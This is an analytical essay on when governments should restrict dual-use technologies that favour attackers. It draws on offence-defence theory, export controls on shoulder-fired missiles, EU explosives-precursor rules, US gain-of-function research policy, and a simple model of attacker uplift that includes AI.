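# When to restrict dual-use technologies that favour attackers

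## What it means for a technology to favour attackers

A dual-use technology is one that people can use for both legitimate and harmful purposes, often through the same function. Ammonium nitrate is used in both fertiliser and explosives. A program that searches a computer network for weak points works the same way for the network's owner and for a thief. Most technologies, including kitchen knives, are dual-use in this loose sense, and governments restrict only a few of them, through licences, export controls, background checks or bans. One reason regulators give is that the technology favours attackers, meaning that a handful of people who have it can do harm that nobody else can prevent.

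Much recent writing on the subject concerns AI. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) apply the term "dual-use" to AI skills that serve both constructive and destructive ends, and they think computer security is the clearest example. A model that can find a flaw in software helps both the engineer who wants to fix it and the intruder who wants to exploit it.

A dual-use technology may help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, describe advanced AI systems as neutral between attack and defence, with some exceptions, and say that how people develop, deploy and control a system determines which side it favours. They still expect uneven results in practice, because exploiting an existing weakness takes less planning and coordination than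 defending everything. A system may also favour attackers in one field and defenders in another.

### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance, a concept from the study of war between states, is the usual way to compare how much attackers and defenders gain. It is how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with preventing, stopping or recovering from the attack. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) credits the political scientist Robert Jervis with starting the theory in 1978. Jervis wanted to know why states that would be content to be left alone still arm against one another and sometimes fight. Part of his answer was that technology and geography affect whether land is easier to take or to hold. Each state can make itself safe without alarming the others when land is easier to hold, but when it is easier to take, a nervous state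 does better to strike first, and its neighbours know this and grow nervous too.

Jervis split the offence-defence balance into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the armies both sides already have, it is better to attack first or wait to be attacked. Twenty years later, in a 1998 paper that Murphy and Stone cite as an early formalisation, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann turned the first question into a ratio: the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the defender's forces. A higher ratio is better for the defender. Defenders have usually had the advantage in land war, and Lohn reports the rule of thumb that an invader needs an army three times the size of the one it faces.

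Two of Jervis's other points also apply to dual-use technology. He thought it mattered a great deal whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, since a state that buys only fortifications threatens nobody. With dual-use technology, this is mostly impossible because the same function serves both attack and defence. He also showed how badly governments can misjudge the balance between the two. Bismarck's quick victories in the nineteenth century convinced European leaders that attackers had the advantage, and they planned for another short war until trench warfare began in 1914.

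Later writers extended the idea from states to small groups and individuals. Lohn's list of attackers in computer security includes states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, disgruntled insiders and people who break into systems for the thrill of it. Corsi and colleagues also broaden the defender from a state to society as a whole. Both changes matter for a regulator. A state can threaten an attacking state's cities and trade in return, but a lone attacker may have nothing to threaten, or may not care. And no central authority decides how a society defends itself, so its defence consists of what millions of firms, hospitals and households each do.

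There is no standard measure of a technology's offence-defence balance. Lohn notes that writers have used the phrase to refer to the stability of relations between rivals, money, the amount of damage and even inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords because of attackers. He doubts that a single definition is possible or worth having, and prefers to ask which way a new technology shifts the balance. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University is stricter, arguing in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (International Security, 2017) that the balance makes sense only for specific operations, with specific goals, between specific adversaries. On her view, "AI favours the attacker" is too vague to support a rule, and a regulator needs a claim that names the attacker, the target and the aim.

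### Four things "asymmetry" can mean

People who say that a technology gives attackers an asymmetric advantage may mean any of four things, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

People who say a technology favours attackers may mean that it lets each attacker do a lot of harm. For example, a burglar who copies the caretaker's master key can rob all two hundred flats in a building, rather than just the one whose lock he picks. Policy documents call this asymmetric impact, meaning harm out of proportion to the number of people or events that cause it. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, 2025 guidance for companies that build the most capable models, lists asymmetric impact as one feature of a systemic risk.

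The extreme case is "easy nukes", a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe in which individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction. In *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet* (Aeon, 2021), they argue that this would be dangerous because, among enough people, there will always be some who would do it, even at great cost to themselves. They leave open whether any such technology exists. A technology can deserve restriction even if the harm it could do falls far below Bostrom's very high threshold for devastation. *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, an Effective Altruism Forum summary of his earlier paper on the idea, gives that threshold as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade.

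A different claim is that attack is cheaper than defence. A burglar can break a ground-floor window with a brick from the garden, while the householder has to buy shutters to stop him. This is Jervis's money question, and it is hard to answer. Lohn mentions an earlier study of his in which estimates of the cost of offensive cyber operations varied by a factor of a million. Slayton adds that costs alone are a poor guide. She would compare the attacker's net benefit, which is the value of attacking minus its cost, with the defender's. Her example is Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's nuclear enrichment plant that she attributes to the United States and Israel. It probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, and by her account it set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. The expensive part was learning how the plant's machinery worked, which took spies as well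 as programmers.

A technology can also favour attackers by making attack available sooner than defence. A video that shows how to open a common lock with a filed-down key can reach every burglar in a city over a weekend, while the city's landlords will take years to change the locks. The defence lag is the time between attackers gaining a capability and most potential victims having a working countermeasure in place. This lag can continue after a countermeasure is released. The WannaCry attack of 2017 used a leaked exploit (a working means of abusing a flaw) to spread through a flaw in Microsoft's Windows. Microsoft had issued a repair about two months earlier, but many of the victims had not installed it.

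The last meaning is that the defender has to cover every gap, because the attacker needs only one. A householder has to check every window every night, because a burglar can get in through any one left unlatched. Slayton describes the software version as a race in which both sides search for flaws scattered at random through a system, the attacker to exploit them and the defender to repair them. The bigger and more complex the system, the less likely the defender is to find every flaw first. Lohn gives a similar example in which a strong defender finds and closes a million openings and a weak attacker finds only a thousand. The attacker still has a way in if even one of the thousand is not among the million.

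That last argument is the most quoted but also the weakest. It assumes that the two sides search independently. If a strong defender finds everything a weak attacker would find, the attacker has nothing left to exploit, as Lohn points out. The argument also assumes that getting through one gap is enough to reach the target. Lohn contrasts "attackers only need one success" with the opposite claim, that attackers must penetrate all defences. An intruder may have to pass a firewall, install software without triggering the antivirus program, and then move data out without raising suspicion, and a mistake at any stage can end the attempt.

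Repeated attempts help the attacker and layered barriers help the defender. Which effect is greater depends on the number of attempts, the number of barriers and the chance of passing each one. Suppose a break-in has to pass five barriers and the attacker gets past each of them half the time. One attempt then succeeds about 3 per cent of the time, but a hundred independent attempts have roughly a 96 per cent chance of at least one success. With ten such barriers, that chance falls to about 9 per cent. Speed also matters. In the model of *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), a small change in how fast defenders detect intruders, relative to how fast intruders break through, matters as much as an exponential change in the number of attacks. Defenders can make up for lost speed by adding layers in proportion. They can also deliberately slow intruders down, for instance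 by requiring a person to approve any large transfer of data.

### How the four come apart

A technology can have one of these asymmetries without the others. In September 2001, hijackers armed with knives used airliners to kill nearly three thousand people, which is about as much harm per attacker as anyone has done without a state's support. But a reinforced cockpit door that locks from the inside is a cheap defence against that attack, and airlines fitted such doors within a couple of years. Shoplifting is the reverse. No shop can watch every shelf all the time, and a thief needs only one unwatched moment, but each theft is small and nobody proposes restricting the everyday items that help thieves hide goods.

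Stuxnet shows that an unfavourable cost balance may not stop an attacker. The operation was expensive and achieved little, but two governments went ahead with it because they cared so much about the target. Slayton concludes that operators of industrial plants should not relax merely because attacking them is expensive.

People most often misjudge technologies that are equally useful to attackers and defenders but still do harm because defenders are slow to adopt them. Murphy and Stone built their paper around this case. Large technology companies hunt for flaws in their own products and sometimes in other people's. Google, for example, used AI to find a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and had it repaired before the faulty version was released. Most organisations do far less. Murphy and Stone cite a British government survey in which only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy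 of applying security updates within two weeks of release, 40 per cent had adopted two-factor authentication (a second check on top of the password), and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year. The 32 per cent is a rough guide to behaviour, since a firm with no written policy may still update promptly. But these are all basic measures, and updates are often free.

Murphy and Stone suspect that the laggards are counting on skilled attackers being scarce and probably going after somebody else. That has been fairly sensible up to now. A tool that makes attacks easy removes this protection from all of them at once, including those who could have used the same tool to defend themselves. When people compare what attackers and defenders *could* do with a technology, they usually assume that the defenders will do it. The comparison may be fair for a well-run bank, but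 it is of little use for a dental practice with one part-time computer technician. The balance also shifts with how much both sides invest, as Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe found in 2019.

The remedy depends on why the technology favours attackers. If a cheap defence exists but people are slow to adopt it, a government can encourage adoption or hold the technology back for a limited time while they catch up. When no defence is known, a delay helps only if someone uses the time to find one.

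### The argument for restriction

With these distinctions in hand, the case for restricting a technology because it favours attackers comes down to four premises:

1. A few people can use the technology to do great harm.
2. Defenders cannot match it in time.
3. A restriction would keep the technology from those few.
4. The restriction costs less than the harm it averts.

If all four hold, the technology should be restricted. The sections below first review how the same questions were handled under earlier controls, then test each of the four in turn.

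High harm per attacker is evidence for premise 1, and the asymmetries of cost, timing and coverage bear on premise 2. None of the four asymmetries bears on premises 3 and 4, so even conclusive proof that a technology favours attackers makes only half of the case. Lock picks illustrate the missing half. Burglars can make their own picks or order them from abroad, and many would rather break in by force. Locksmiths need picks every working day, as do the professionals who test locks and report flaws to manufacturers. If burglars evaded a ban on picks and lock testers obeyed it, doors would be less secure than before. Any restriction on a dual-use technology runs this risk, because defenders also use the function it takes from attackers.

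The premises are also matters of degree, and the benefit of a restriction depends on their product. Suppose that selling lock picks freely in a town adds 10 million pounds a year to what burglars would have stolen without them, and that requiring a licence would keep picks from a fifth of burglars. The licence would then prevent about 2 million pounds of losses a year. If it costs locksmiths, lock testers and locked-out tenants 3 million a year, the town is better off without it, even though picks favour burglars.

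## Reasons and tests in earlier controls

Regulators rarely have figures as clear as those for the lock picks. When governments have restricted goods or research because a few people could do great harm with them, they have mostly used short written criteria and left the rest to officials' judgement. Their rules on shoulder-fired missiles, bomb-making chemicals and dangerous biological research show which of the four premises they felt they had to prove and which they assumed.

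### Shoulder-fired missiles

A man-portable air defence system, or MANPADS, is an anti-aircraft missile that one person or a small crew can carry and fire. Only armed forces have a lawful use for it, so it is less obviously dual-use than fertiliser, but few weapons let one person do so much harm. In November 2002 attackers in Mombasa, Kenya, fired two at an Israeli holiday jet carrying more than 250 people just after it took off, but both missed.

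Some forty states, including the United States, Russia and India, coordinate their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members agreed rules for shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles in 2000 and extended them in 2003 and 2007. The reason given in the text, reprinted in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), is the threat from unauthorised spread and use, "especially to civil aviation, peace-keeping, crisis management and anti-terrorist operations". The Small Arms Survey's *Locking onto Target* (2005) adds that the missiles' usefulness to insurgents in Chechnya and Iraq kept up the pressure for stricter control.

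The written criteria concern the buyer. Before approving a sale, the exporting government considers whether the missiles might be diverted or misused in the buyer's country, whether the buyer can and will prevent theft and resale, and how well it guards its stores. Senior officials decide on each sale separately and may approve sales only to governments or their authorised agents. The buyer must promise not to re-export the missiles without consent. It should also count them every month and, where the design permits, store them well away from their firing mechanisms, so that a thief who breaks into one store cannot get a working weapon.

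Lawful users lose very little under these rules. An army has to do paperwork and pay for guards, and no civilian needs the missile, so premise 4 is easy to satisfy.

Evidence that the rules work is harder to find. The US State Department counted about forty civilian aircraft hit by such missiles between the 1970s and 2011, with more than 800 deaths, and by then American programmes had helped other countries destroy over 30,000 surplus missiles. These figures show the scale of the threat and of the effort to reduce it, but not how many attacks the export rules prevented. Checks on a buyer also cannot allow for its collapse decades later. American officials estimated that Libya's government had about 20,000 of the missiles before the war of 2011, when looters emptied many of the stores.

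Laser jammers can also defend airliners against these missiles. In 2005 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that fitting them to the country's 6,800 airliners would cost about 11 billion dollars, plus about 2 billion a year to run them. RAND advised the government to wait. Premise 2 requires this kind of comparison, but the Wassenaar rules on these missiles don't include one.

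### Explosives precursors

Explosives precursors are ordinary chemicals that people can also use to make bombs. Hydrogen peroxide, for example, bleaches hair and disinfects swimming pools. Regulators cannot reserve it for governments, as they can missiles, because millions of people use it for innocent purposes.

The stated aim of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) is to limit the public's access to substances that someone could misuse to make explosives illegally, and to ensure that sellers report suspicious transactions. The written criterion is mostly concentration. Anyone may buy hydrogen peroxide of up to 12 per cent by weight. Between 12 and 35 per cent, a member of the public needs a licence, and each country may choose whether to offer licences (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2018)209*). Above 35 per cent, no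 licence is available to the public. The public can freely buy the chemicals on a longer list, including aluminium powder, but sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours.

The preamble justifies the upper limit by weighing harm against use. The legislators concluded that above this limit the risk of bomb-making outweighs the public's "negligible legitimate use", because weaker solutions or other products do the same job. Officials apply similar reasoning when they decide whether to license an individual. They consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether something safer would do, whether they have a criminal record and where the chemical will be stored.

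This control comes closer to the full argument for restriction than the missile rules do, because it deals openly with the burden on lawful users. It works because the bomb-maker and the hairdresser's customer need different strengths of the same liquid, so a concentration limit can separate them without anyone having to guess their intentions. Many dual-use technologies have no such threshold, so regulators have to check people instead.

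Hobbyists lose access, such as model-aircraft enthusiasts who want strong fuel additives. Businesses and farmers keep theirs, but the seller has to record the customer's identity, trade and intended use. That exemption is the easiest way around the rules. Anders Breivik, whose bomb killed eight people in Oslo in July 2011, had registered a farming business, which gave him a plausible reason to order fertiliser in bulk.

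The EU adopted a weaker version of these controls in 2013, but attackers still used home-made explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016 and Manchester in 2017. Legislators took this as a reason to tighten the rules. It could equally be evidence that such rules do not stop determined attackers. The bombings alone cannot show which reading is right, since nobody knows how many other plots failed because the plotters could not get ingredients. According to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019), the current version has applied since February 2021 and was due to be evaluated by 2 February 2026. Even a sharp fall in bombings since 2021 would be hard to credit to the regulation, because attackers can switch to knives and vehicles for unrelated reasons. Counts of suspicious-purchase reports are easier to collect, but they measure how alert shopkeepers are.

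### Research that could make a pandemic worse

In biology the dangerous item may be a result that nobody has produced yet. Regulators therefore have to decide whether scientists should do an experiment and, if they do, whether they should publish the result.

Most of the later rules derive from a 2004 report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, by a committee of the US National Research Council under the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that should be reviewed before they go ahead: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or help someone turn it into a weapon. The committee's difficulty was that the open exchange of ideas and materials could help a bioterrorist but also produced vaccines and treatments.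 The committee wanted scientists to do most of the reviewing themselves.

The hardest test of that approach came in 2011. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the usual laboratory stand-in for people. H5N1 had by then killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. That December, the US government's advisory board on biosecurity asked the journals to leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Supporters of full publication replied that health officials needed the same details to recognise dangerous mutations in wild birds and poultry. In March 2012, after reviewing revised papers, the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's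 manuscript as a controlled export, so he needed a licence before sending it to an American journal. Both papers appeared in full that year.

The Fink list was little help here. The experiments were clearly on it, since they concerned how a virus spreads and which species it infects. But the board members disagreed about whether the results would help attackers or defenders more, and the list includes no method for deciding that. The experiments had also already been done by the time the board debated them.

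American officials then moved the decision earlier, to the point of funding. In October 2014 the government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the US, later exempted ten of them. The exemptions are some of the best evidence available on how much worthwhile research such controls can stop, since officials thought after review that nearly half of the projects should continue. In 2017 they replaced the pause with case-by-case review. One condition for funding was that no safer method could answer the same question equally well, which resembles the European test of whether a weaker chemical would be enough.

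In May 2024 the government issued a broader policy with two categories. One covered certain kinds of experiment with listed pathogens and toxins. The other covered work that might create or enhance a pathogen capable of "wide and uncontrollable spread" among people. Research institutions were to identify such work and the funding agency would decide on it, while its parent department would also review the most dangerous work. The government quickly rescinded the policy (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025). On 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to take effect, President Trump issued an executive order telling officials to replace it within 120 days.

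The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, gives a blunter reason than its predecessors. It states that in some clear cases the potential benefits do not outweigh the risks, and that nobody should do such research "in any circumstance". The policy bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes that qualify. They include undermining vaccines or immunity, conferring resistance to treatments, increasing transmissibility and recreating an extinct agent, so most of the Fink list has survived for 22 years. Research on the list used to be reviewed by the researchers' peers, but now it loses federal funding.

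ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary from the US health department's preparedness office, explains that everyone involved in a project must attest that it falls outside the banned categories before funding or work can proceed, and that an independent third-party body will review potentially dangerous research. It also lists what remains lawful, including developing medicines and vaccines against bioterrorism.

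The new policy moves away from a limited list of pathogens towards a test of consequences, as Galen Cobb of a federation of American biology societies points out in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026). A scientist can check a list in a minute, but a newly discovered virus will not be on it. A test of consequences covers the new virus, but the scientist has to predict how an experiment will turn out before doing it, and the laboratory could lose its grant over an honest mistake. Whether an experiment will make a virus more dangerous is often exactly what the scientist is trying to find out, so the test is less clear than ASPR suggests in calling it "a single, clear standard".

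The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026, so there is no evidence yet about its results. Infectious-disease specialists warn in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) that it could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. The American Society for Microbiology has a similar worry, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. Both warnings describe the loss to expect from a ban when defenders use the same methods as attackers. Neither includes an estimate of how much preparedness would be lost, and the government has not published an estimate of how much danger the ban would remove.

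A funding ban also fits premise 3 awkwardly, because it binds people who take public money, and terrorists don't need public grants. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that American oversight applies mainly to federally funded work and leaves gaps elsewhere. The ban can still help prevent laboratory accidents and keep a dangerous method from being developed and published. A regulator who relies on it as a precedent should recognise that it limits the creation of new knowledge but does little to keep existing knowledge from attackers.

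### Three general tests for a control list

Each of the rules above covers one kind of danger. Officials also need a way to decide which technologies to regulate. Three well-known attempts to provide one are the Wassenaar Arrangement's selection criteria, a section of American export law, and a framework by the biosecurity scholar Jonathan Tucker.

The Wassenaar criteria date from 1994 and were amended in 2004 and 2005. To qualify for control, a dual-use item must be a major or key element in developing, producing, using or improving military capabilities. Members then consider whether buyers can get it from countries outside the group, whether export controls on it would be effective, whether they can specify it clearly and objectively, and whether another control regime already covers it. One stricter list covers items that matter for advanced weapons, and another covers items that matter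 for the most advanced ones. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page still carries the criteria alongside lists last amended in December 2025.

An official can answer most of these practical questions with a catalogue and a few telephone calls. Precise specification matters because customs officers can enforce a limit on a machine's accuracy, which they can measure, but not a ban on "dangerous machines". By this standard, the hydrogen peroxide limit is very good and the new American test for biological research is poor.

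Section 1758 of the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is aimed at technologies too new to be on a list. Congress told the president to set up a regular process to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are "essential to the national security of the United States", and did not define "essential". The text, available in full from FindLaw, names three matters that officials have to take into account:

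- how far foreign countries have developed the technology;
- what export controls might do to its development in the United States;
- how effective the controls would be in limiting its spread to foreign countries.

After the public has had a chance to comment, the Commerce Secretary sets the level of control, considering who would use the technology and for what. The Secretary must require at least a licence for exports to embargoed countries, with some exceptions. One exception lets companies sell finished products, with the technology that goes with them, if they generally offer both to their customers.

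Congress also evidently doubted that a control would be worth much if other suppliers ignored it, so the Secretary of State has to propose each identified technology to the relevant international regimes. If a regime has not adopted it after three years, the agency in charge may decide whether national security still warrants an American control.

Tucker's framework appeared in *Innovation, Dual Use, and Security* (2012), his edited collection of studies on biology and chemistry. The arms-control specialist Michael Moodie reviewed it in the Arms Control Association's *Managing the Security Risks of Emerging Technologies*. Tucker's contributors rated each technology high, medium or low on two sets of factors. The first set measures the risk of misuse, based on how accessible the technology is, how easy it is to misuse, how much harm could follow and how soon. The second measures how governable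 the technology is, based on its maturity, the number of scientific disciplines it combines, whether it consists more of equipment or of information, how fast it is advancing and how far it has spread around the world.

They applied this to 14 technologies. Only one, a class of miniature devices for making chemicals, rated high on both risk and governability, and Tucker and his co-author Kirk Bansak made it the top priority for regulators. Five others, including the synthesis of viral genomes, had a mix of high and medium ratings. It is sensible to put effort first where the danger is high and rules can reduce it. But this means an extremely dangerous technology ranks lower if it is hard to govern, even though someone may still have to deal with it.

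Moodie admired the rigour of the case studies but doubted that another equally expert group would have given the same ratings. He also objected that the framework takes for granted that some people will want to misuse the technology. Tucker made this assumption because he thought there was too little evidence about motives to do otherwise. In response, Moodie cited the book's own chapter on Amiton, an insecticide that became a nerve agent only after a network of government and industry scientists had worked to convert it. He argued that if misuse takes that much deliberate effort, the assessment should consider who might make that effort.

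The table sets the three tests side by side.

| | Wassenaar Arrangement criteria | Section 1758 | Tucker's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Major or key element of a military capability | Essential to US national security | Size of the potential harm |
| Ease of use by an attacker | No factor | End uses and end users, when setting the level of control | Accessibility, ease of misuse, how soon misuse could come |
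| Availability elsewhere | Supply from non-member countries | Development in foreign countries | International spread |
| Whether a control would work | Ability to control exports; clear, objective specification | Effectiveness in limiting spread to foreign countries | Maturity, equipment or information, number of disciplines, rate of advance |
| Cost to lawful users | No factor for the basic list; ordinary commercial materials stay off the stricter lists | Effect on US development of the technology | No scored factor |
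| Whether defenders can keep up | No factor | No factor | No scored factor |
| Who decides | Member states together; each then licenses its own exports | President and federal agencies; Commerce Secretary sets controls | A panel of experts |
| Result | A place on a control list | A licence requirement or other control | A ranking of priorities |

### The missing question about defenders

All three tests cover severity, availability and control. None has a separate criterion for premise 2, whether defenders can match the capability in time, although that is what people usually mean when they say a technology favours attackers.

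The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement have a separate list of questions for judging whether a country is building up too many conventional weapons, and some of the questions are directly about defence. One concerns features that make a weapon more destabilising, for instance that "there are few or no countermeasures". Another is whether forces in the region would find the build-up difficult or impossible to counter. Both are about defence by neighbouring armies, not by civilian institutions such as airports or hospitals.

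The biology lists, by contrast, require reviewers to consider defence. Three of Fink's seven kinds of experiment are dangerous because they defeat a vaccine, a drug or a diagnostic test, and the 2026 policy keeps vaccines and treatments among its criteria. But reviewers consider only whether an experiment would weaken a defence that exists today. The criteria do not cover whether scientists could produce a new vaccine within a year, or whether most people would get it.

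The most direct treatment is in the National Academies' *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* (2018), a study commissioned by the US Defense Department. The study drew on several earlier frameworks, including Tucker's, and rated technologies on ease of use, suitability as a weapon, the expertise and resources an attacker would need and, as ASIS International reports, the ability to mitigate an attack. Mitigation included whether authorities would recognise an attack and how well they could treat the victims. So experts can assess defence in much the same way as they assess severity. But the study only advised the department on what to worry about, and did not put anything on a control list.

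The omission may be acceptable for a quick ranking, because a panel using Tucker's framework might already give a virus a lower rating for potential harm if a good vaccine is in every pharmacy. But readers couldn't tell from the rating alone whether it relied on a defence. One panel might rate a virus "medium" because it is mild, while another rates a deadly virus "medium" because a vaccine exists. The second rating should change if the vaccine stops being effective or people don't take it.

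An explicit answer about defence would also indicate when a restriction could end. If officials limit a technology because hospitals need two years to prepare, they can check after two years whether the hospitals are ready. Section 1758 provides for reconsidering a control after three years if other governments refuse to join in. The European precursor rules set a fixed date for evaluation. Neither text makes better defence a condition for relaxing the control.

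Drafters probably left the question out because the answer seemed obvious in their cases. No city can protect every crowd against home-made bombs, and few airlines would pay to put jammers on every plane. Someone who wants to restrict a less familiar technology cannot assume the answer is obvious, and has no standard official test to use.

The tests also include little about benefits. Section 1758 includes the effect on American developers, but they are only one kind of lawful user. In Geneva in 2019, international experts tried out two frameworks for assessing biological risks, but had only begun to discuss a comparable way to assess benefits. A regulator can therefore complete every part of the tests and still not know whether premise 4 is true.

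### Whether "national security" means the same thing

A serious objection to using these export controls as precedents at all is that "national security" covers ordinary rivalry between states, and much of export control is about keeping rivals behind. The Wassenaar Arrangement (2001) describes its purpose as preventing destabilising accumulations of arms and military capabilities. The United States controls the Arrangement's dual-use items for "National Security (NS) reasons", according to *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, a US government page. Even the word "asymmetric" can refer to rivalry. The White House (2026) warned that potential adversaries "seek asymmetric capabilities to counter U.S. military superiority", by which it meant a weaker state offsetting a stronger one. On this view, a regulator who cites section 1758 to justify restricting a tool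 that helps lone attackers is relying on a provision that was justified by a different argument.

The objection is right about much of the law, as we can see from who is still allowed to have the item. Under section 1758, an American company can sell a controlled technology to an American customer without an export licence, but may need one to send it abroad. That makes sense if the worry is a foreign state, but little sense if the worry is that any small group might misuse the technology, since some of those groups are in the United States. The EU's precursor rules, by contrast, restrict members of the public at home, whatever their nationality, but not businesses. The missile rules let governments buy, including governments that are one another's rivals, and shut out everyone else.

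The 2026 biology policy contains both kinds of rule. Its ban on dangerous gain-of-function research depends on what the experiment might produce. Its other restricted category, international research of concern, is based on where the research is done and who does it. The University of Notre Dame's *Life Sciences Research* defines it as research "conducted in foreign countries of concern or by foreign entities of concern". A foreign laboratory may well have weaker safety rules, and the risk of accidents would then be a reason for the restriction, but that needs a separate argument.

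But the two purposes can overlap without being the same. A government may legitimately use an export law to keep a weapon from terrorists, and Wassenaar members have explicitly done so. In 2004 they expanded their list of questions for judging arms build-ups to cover diversion to terrorist groups and individual terrorists. Even rivals can share this purpose, as the missile rules show. Russia and the United States compete to sell weapons and have each armed the other's enemies, yet both belong to an arrangement whose members agreed to keep these missiles from private buyers.

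A regulator can therefore use a national-security law to restrict a technology that favours attackers, but must show separately that it does favour them, because a finding that the technology is "essential to the national security of the United States" does not establish this. Once a rival state can make the item itself, there is little reason to keep a control meant to hold that state back, but a control meant to keep the item from individuals may still be useful, provided the rival also keeps it from them.

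Samuel Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, identifies three assumptions behind international export controls: that governments can know against whom to direct them, can control the transfer of technology, and can define the items. The Wassenaar selection criteria include checks on the second and third assumptions but not the first, perhaps because controls aimed at states usually target a short list of countries. There is no such list for lone attackers, and officials usually learn a name only after an attack or a chance arrest.

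## Estimating what attackers gain

Officials who want to establish premise 1, that a few people can use the technology to do great harm, rarely know who those people are, so they have to estimate how many might try, how far each would get and how much damage a successful attack would do. The important figure for a decision about restriction is uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the technology than without it. Uplift varies from person to person, as when a lock-picking video helps an untrained teenager a lot but doesn't help a locksmith at all.

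### The chain from intent to harm

For an attack to succeed, someone has to want to do harm and decide to try. They then have to acquire materials, produce a working weapon and deliver it to the target. The harm to expect in a given period is

expected harm = N × a × s₁ × s₂ × s₃ × D

Here N is the number of would-be attackers and a is the share of them who make an attempt. s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the chances of getting through acquisition, production and delivery, each measured among people who passed the previous stage. D is the average damage from a completed attack. Because the terms are multiplied together, one very small term keeps the total small.

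*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models whether the greater danger of biological attack comes from the many people with few resources or the few with a lot. In the model, an actor has to pass a series of steps, and the chance of passing each one rises with the actor's power, which includes skill, money and equipment. Powerful actors are much rarer than weak ones, but they are still more likely to be behind an attack that takes many steps. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely attackers. If some steps are harder than others, the hardest one limits what actors can achieve the most.

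A product that lets its buyer skip steps can change who is most likely to carry out a successful attack. Suppose a thousand amateurs each have a 20% chance of completing any given step, and a single well-funded laboratory has a 90% chance. If an attack takes six steps, the expected number of successes is 0.06 for all the amateurs together and 0.53 for the laboratory. If it takes two steps, the expected number rises to 40 for the amateurs and 0.8 for the laboratory.

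Nobody has measured the power of would-be attackers, so the model is better for comparing assumptions than for predicting attacks. More detailed models have the same problem. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by how many deaths to expect if terrorists used them. The National Academies pointed out in a review that the estimates and rankings depended on the assumptions behind each of the model's many steps.

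A rougher approach is to ask which steps of an attack are hard. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological* (2024) divides a biological attack into six steps: forming the intent, choosing a method, obtaining genetic data, creating the pathogen, testing it and releasing it. It rates the first three as easy, creation and testing as hard, and release as in between. These ratings are only illustrative, but they suggest looking first at the hard steps, since help with an easy step adds little. CSET's diagram of biological harm marks a similar boundary between planning an attack and starting physical work.

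### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people in a country would like to poison a crowd, and 100 of them try in a given decade. Half of those who try get the ingredients, one in fifty of those makes a working poison, and one in ten of those delivers it. So 0.1 per cent of the people who try complete an attack. If a completed attack kills 200 people, the expected toll is 20 deaths a decade.

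If a new tool makes production ten times as likely to succeed, the share of attackers able to finish rises from 0.1 per cent to 1 per cent, and the expected toll rises to 200.

That calculation probably overstates the gain, because it assumes that the people the tool helps are as good at delivery as those who could have made the poison without it. Someone who can make a poison unaided is likely to be careful and technically able, and those qualities also help with delivery. If only one in a hundred of the newcomers can deliver the poison, delivery remains the bottleneck and the expected toll rises from 20 to just 38.

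| | Acquire | Produce | Deliver | Share who finish | Expected deaths per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 50% | 2% | 10% | 0.1% | 20 |
| Tool, newcomers deliver as well as others | 50% | 20% | 10% | 1% | 200 |
| Tool, newcomers deliver badly | 50% | 20% | 10% for those who could produce unaided, 1% for newcomers | 0.19% | 38 |

An experiment that tested only production would find the same tenfold improvement in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a regulator needs evidence about how well the kind of person who would attempt an attack because of the tool can handle delivery.

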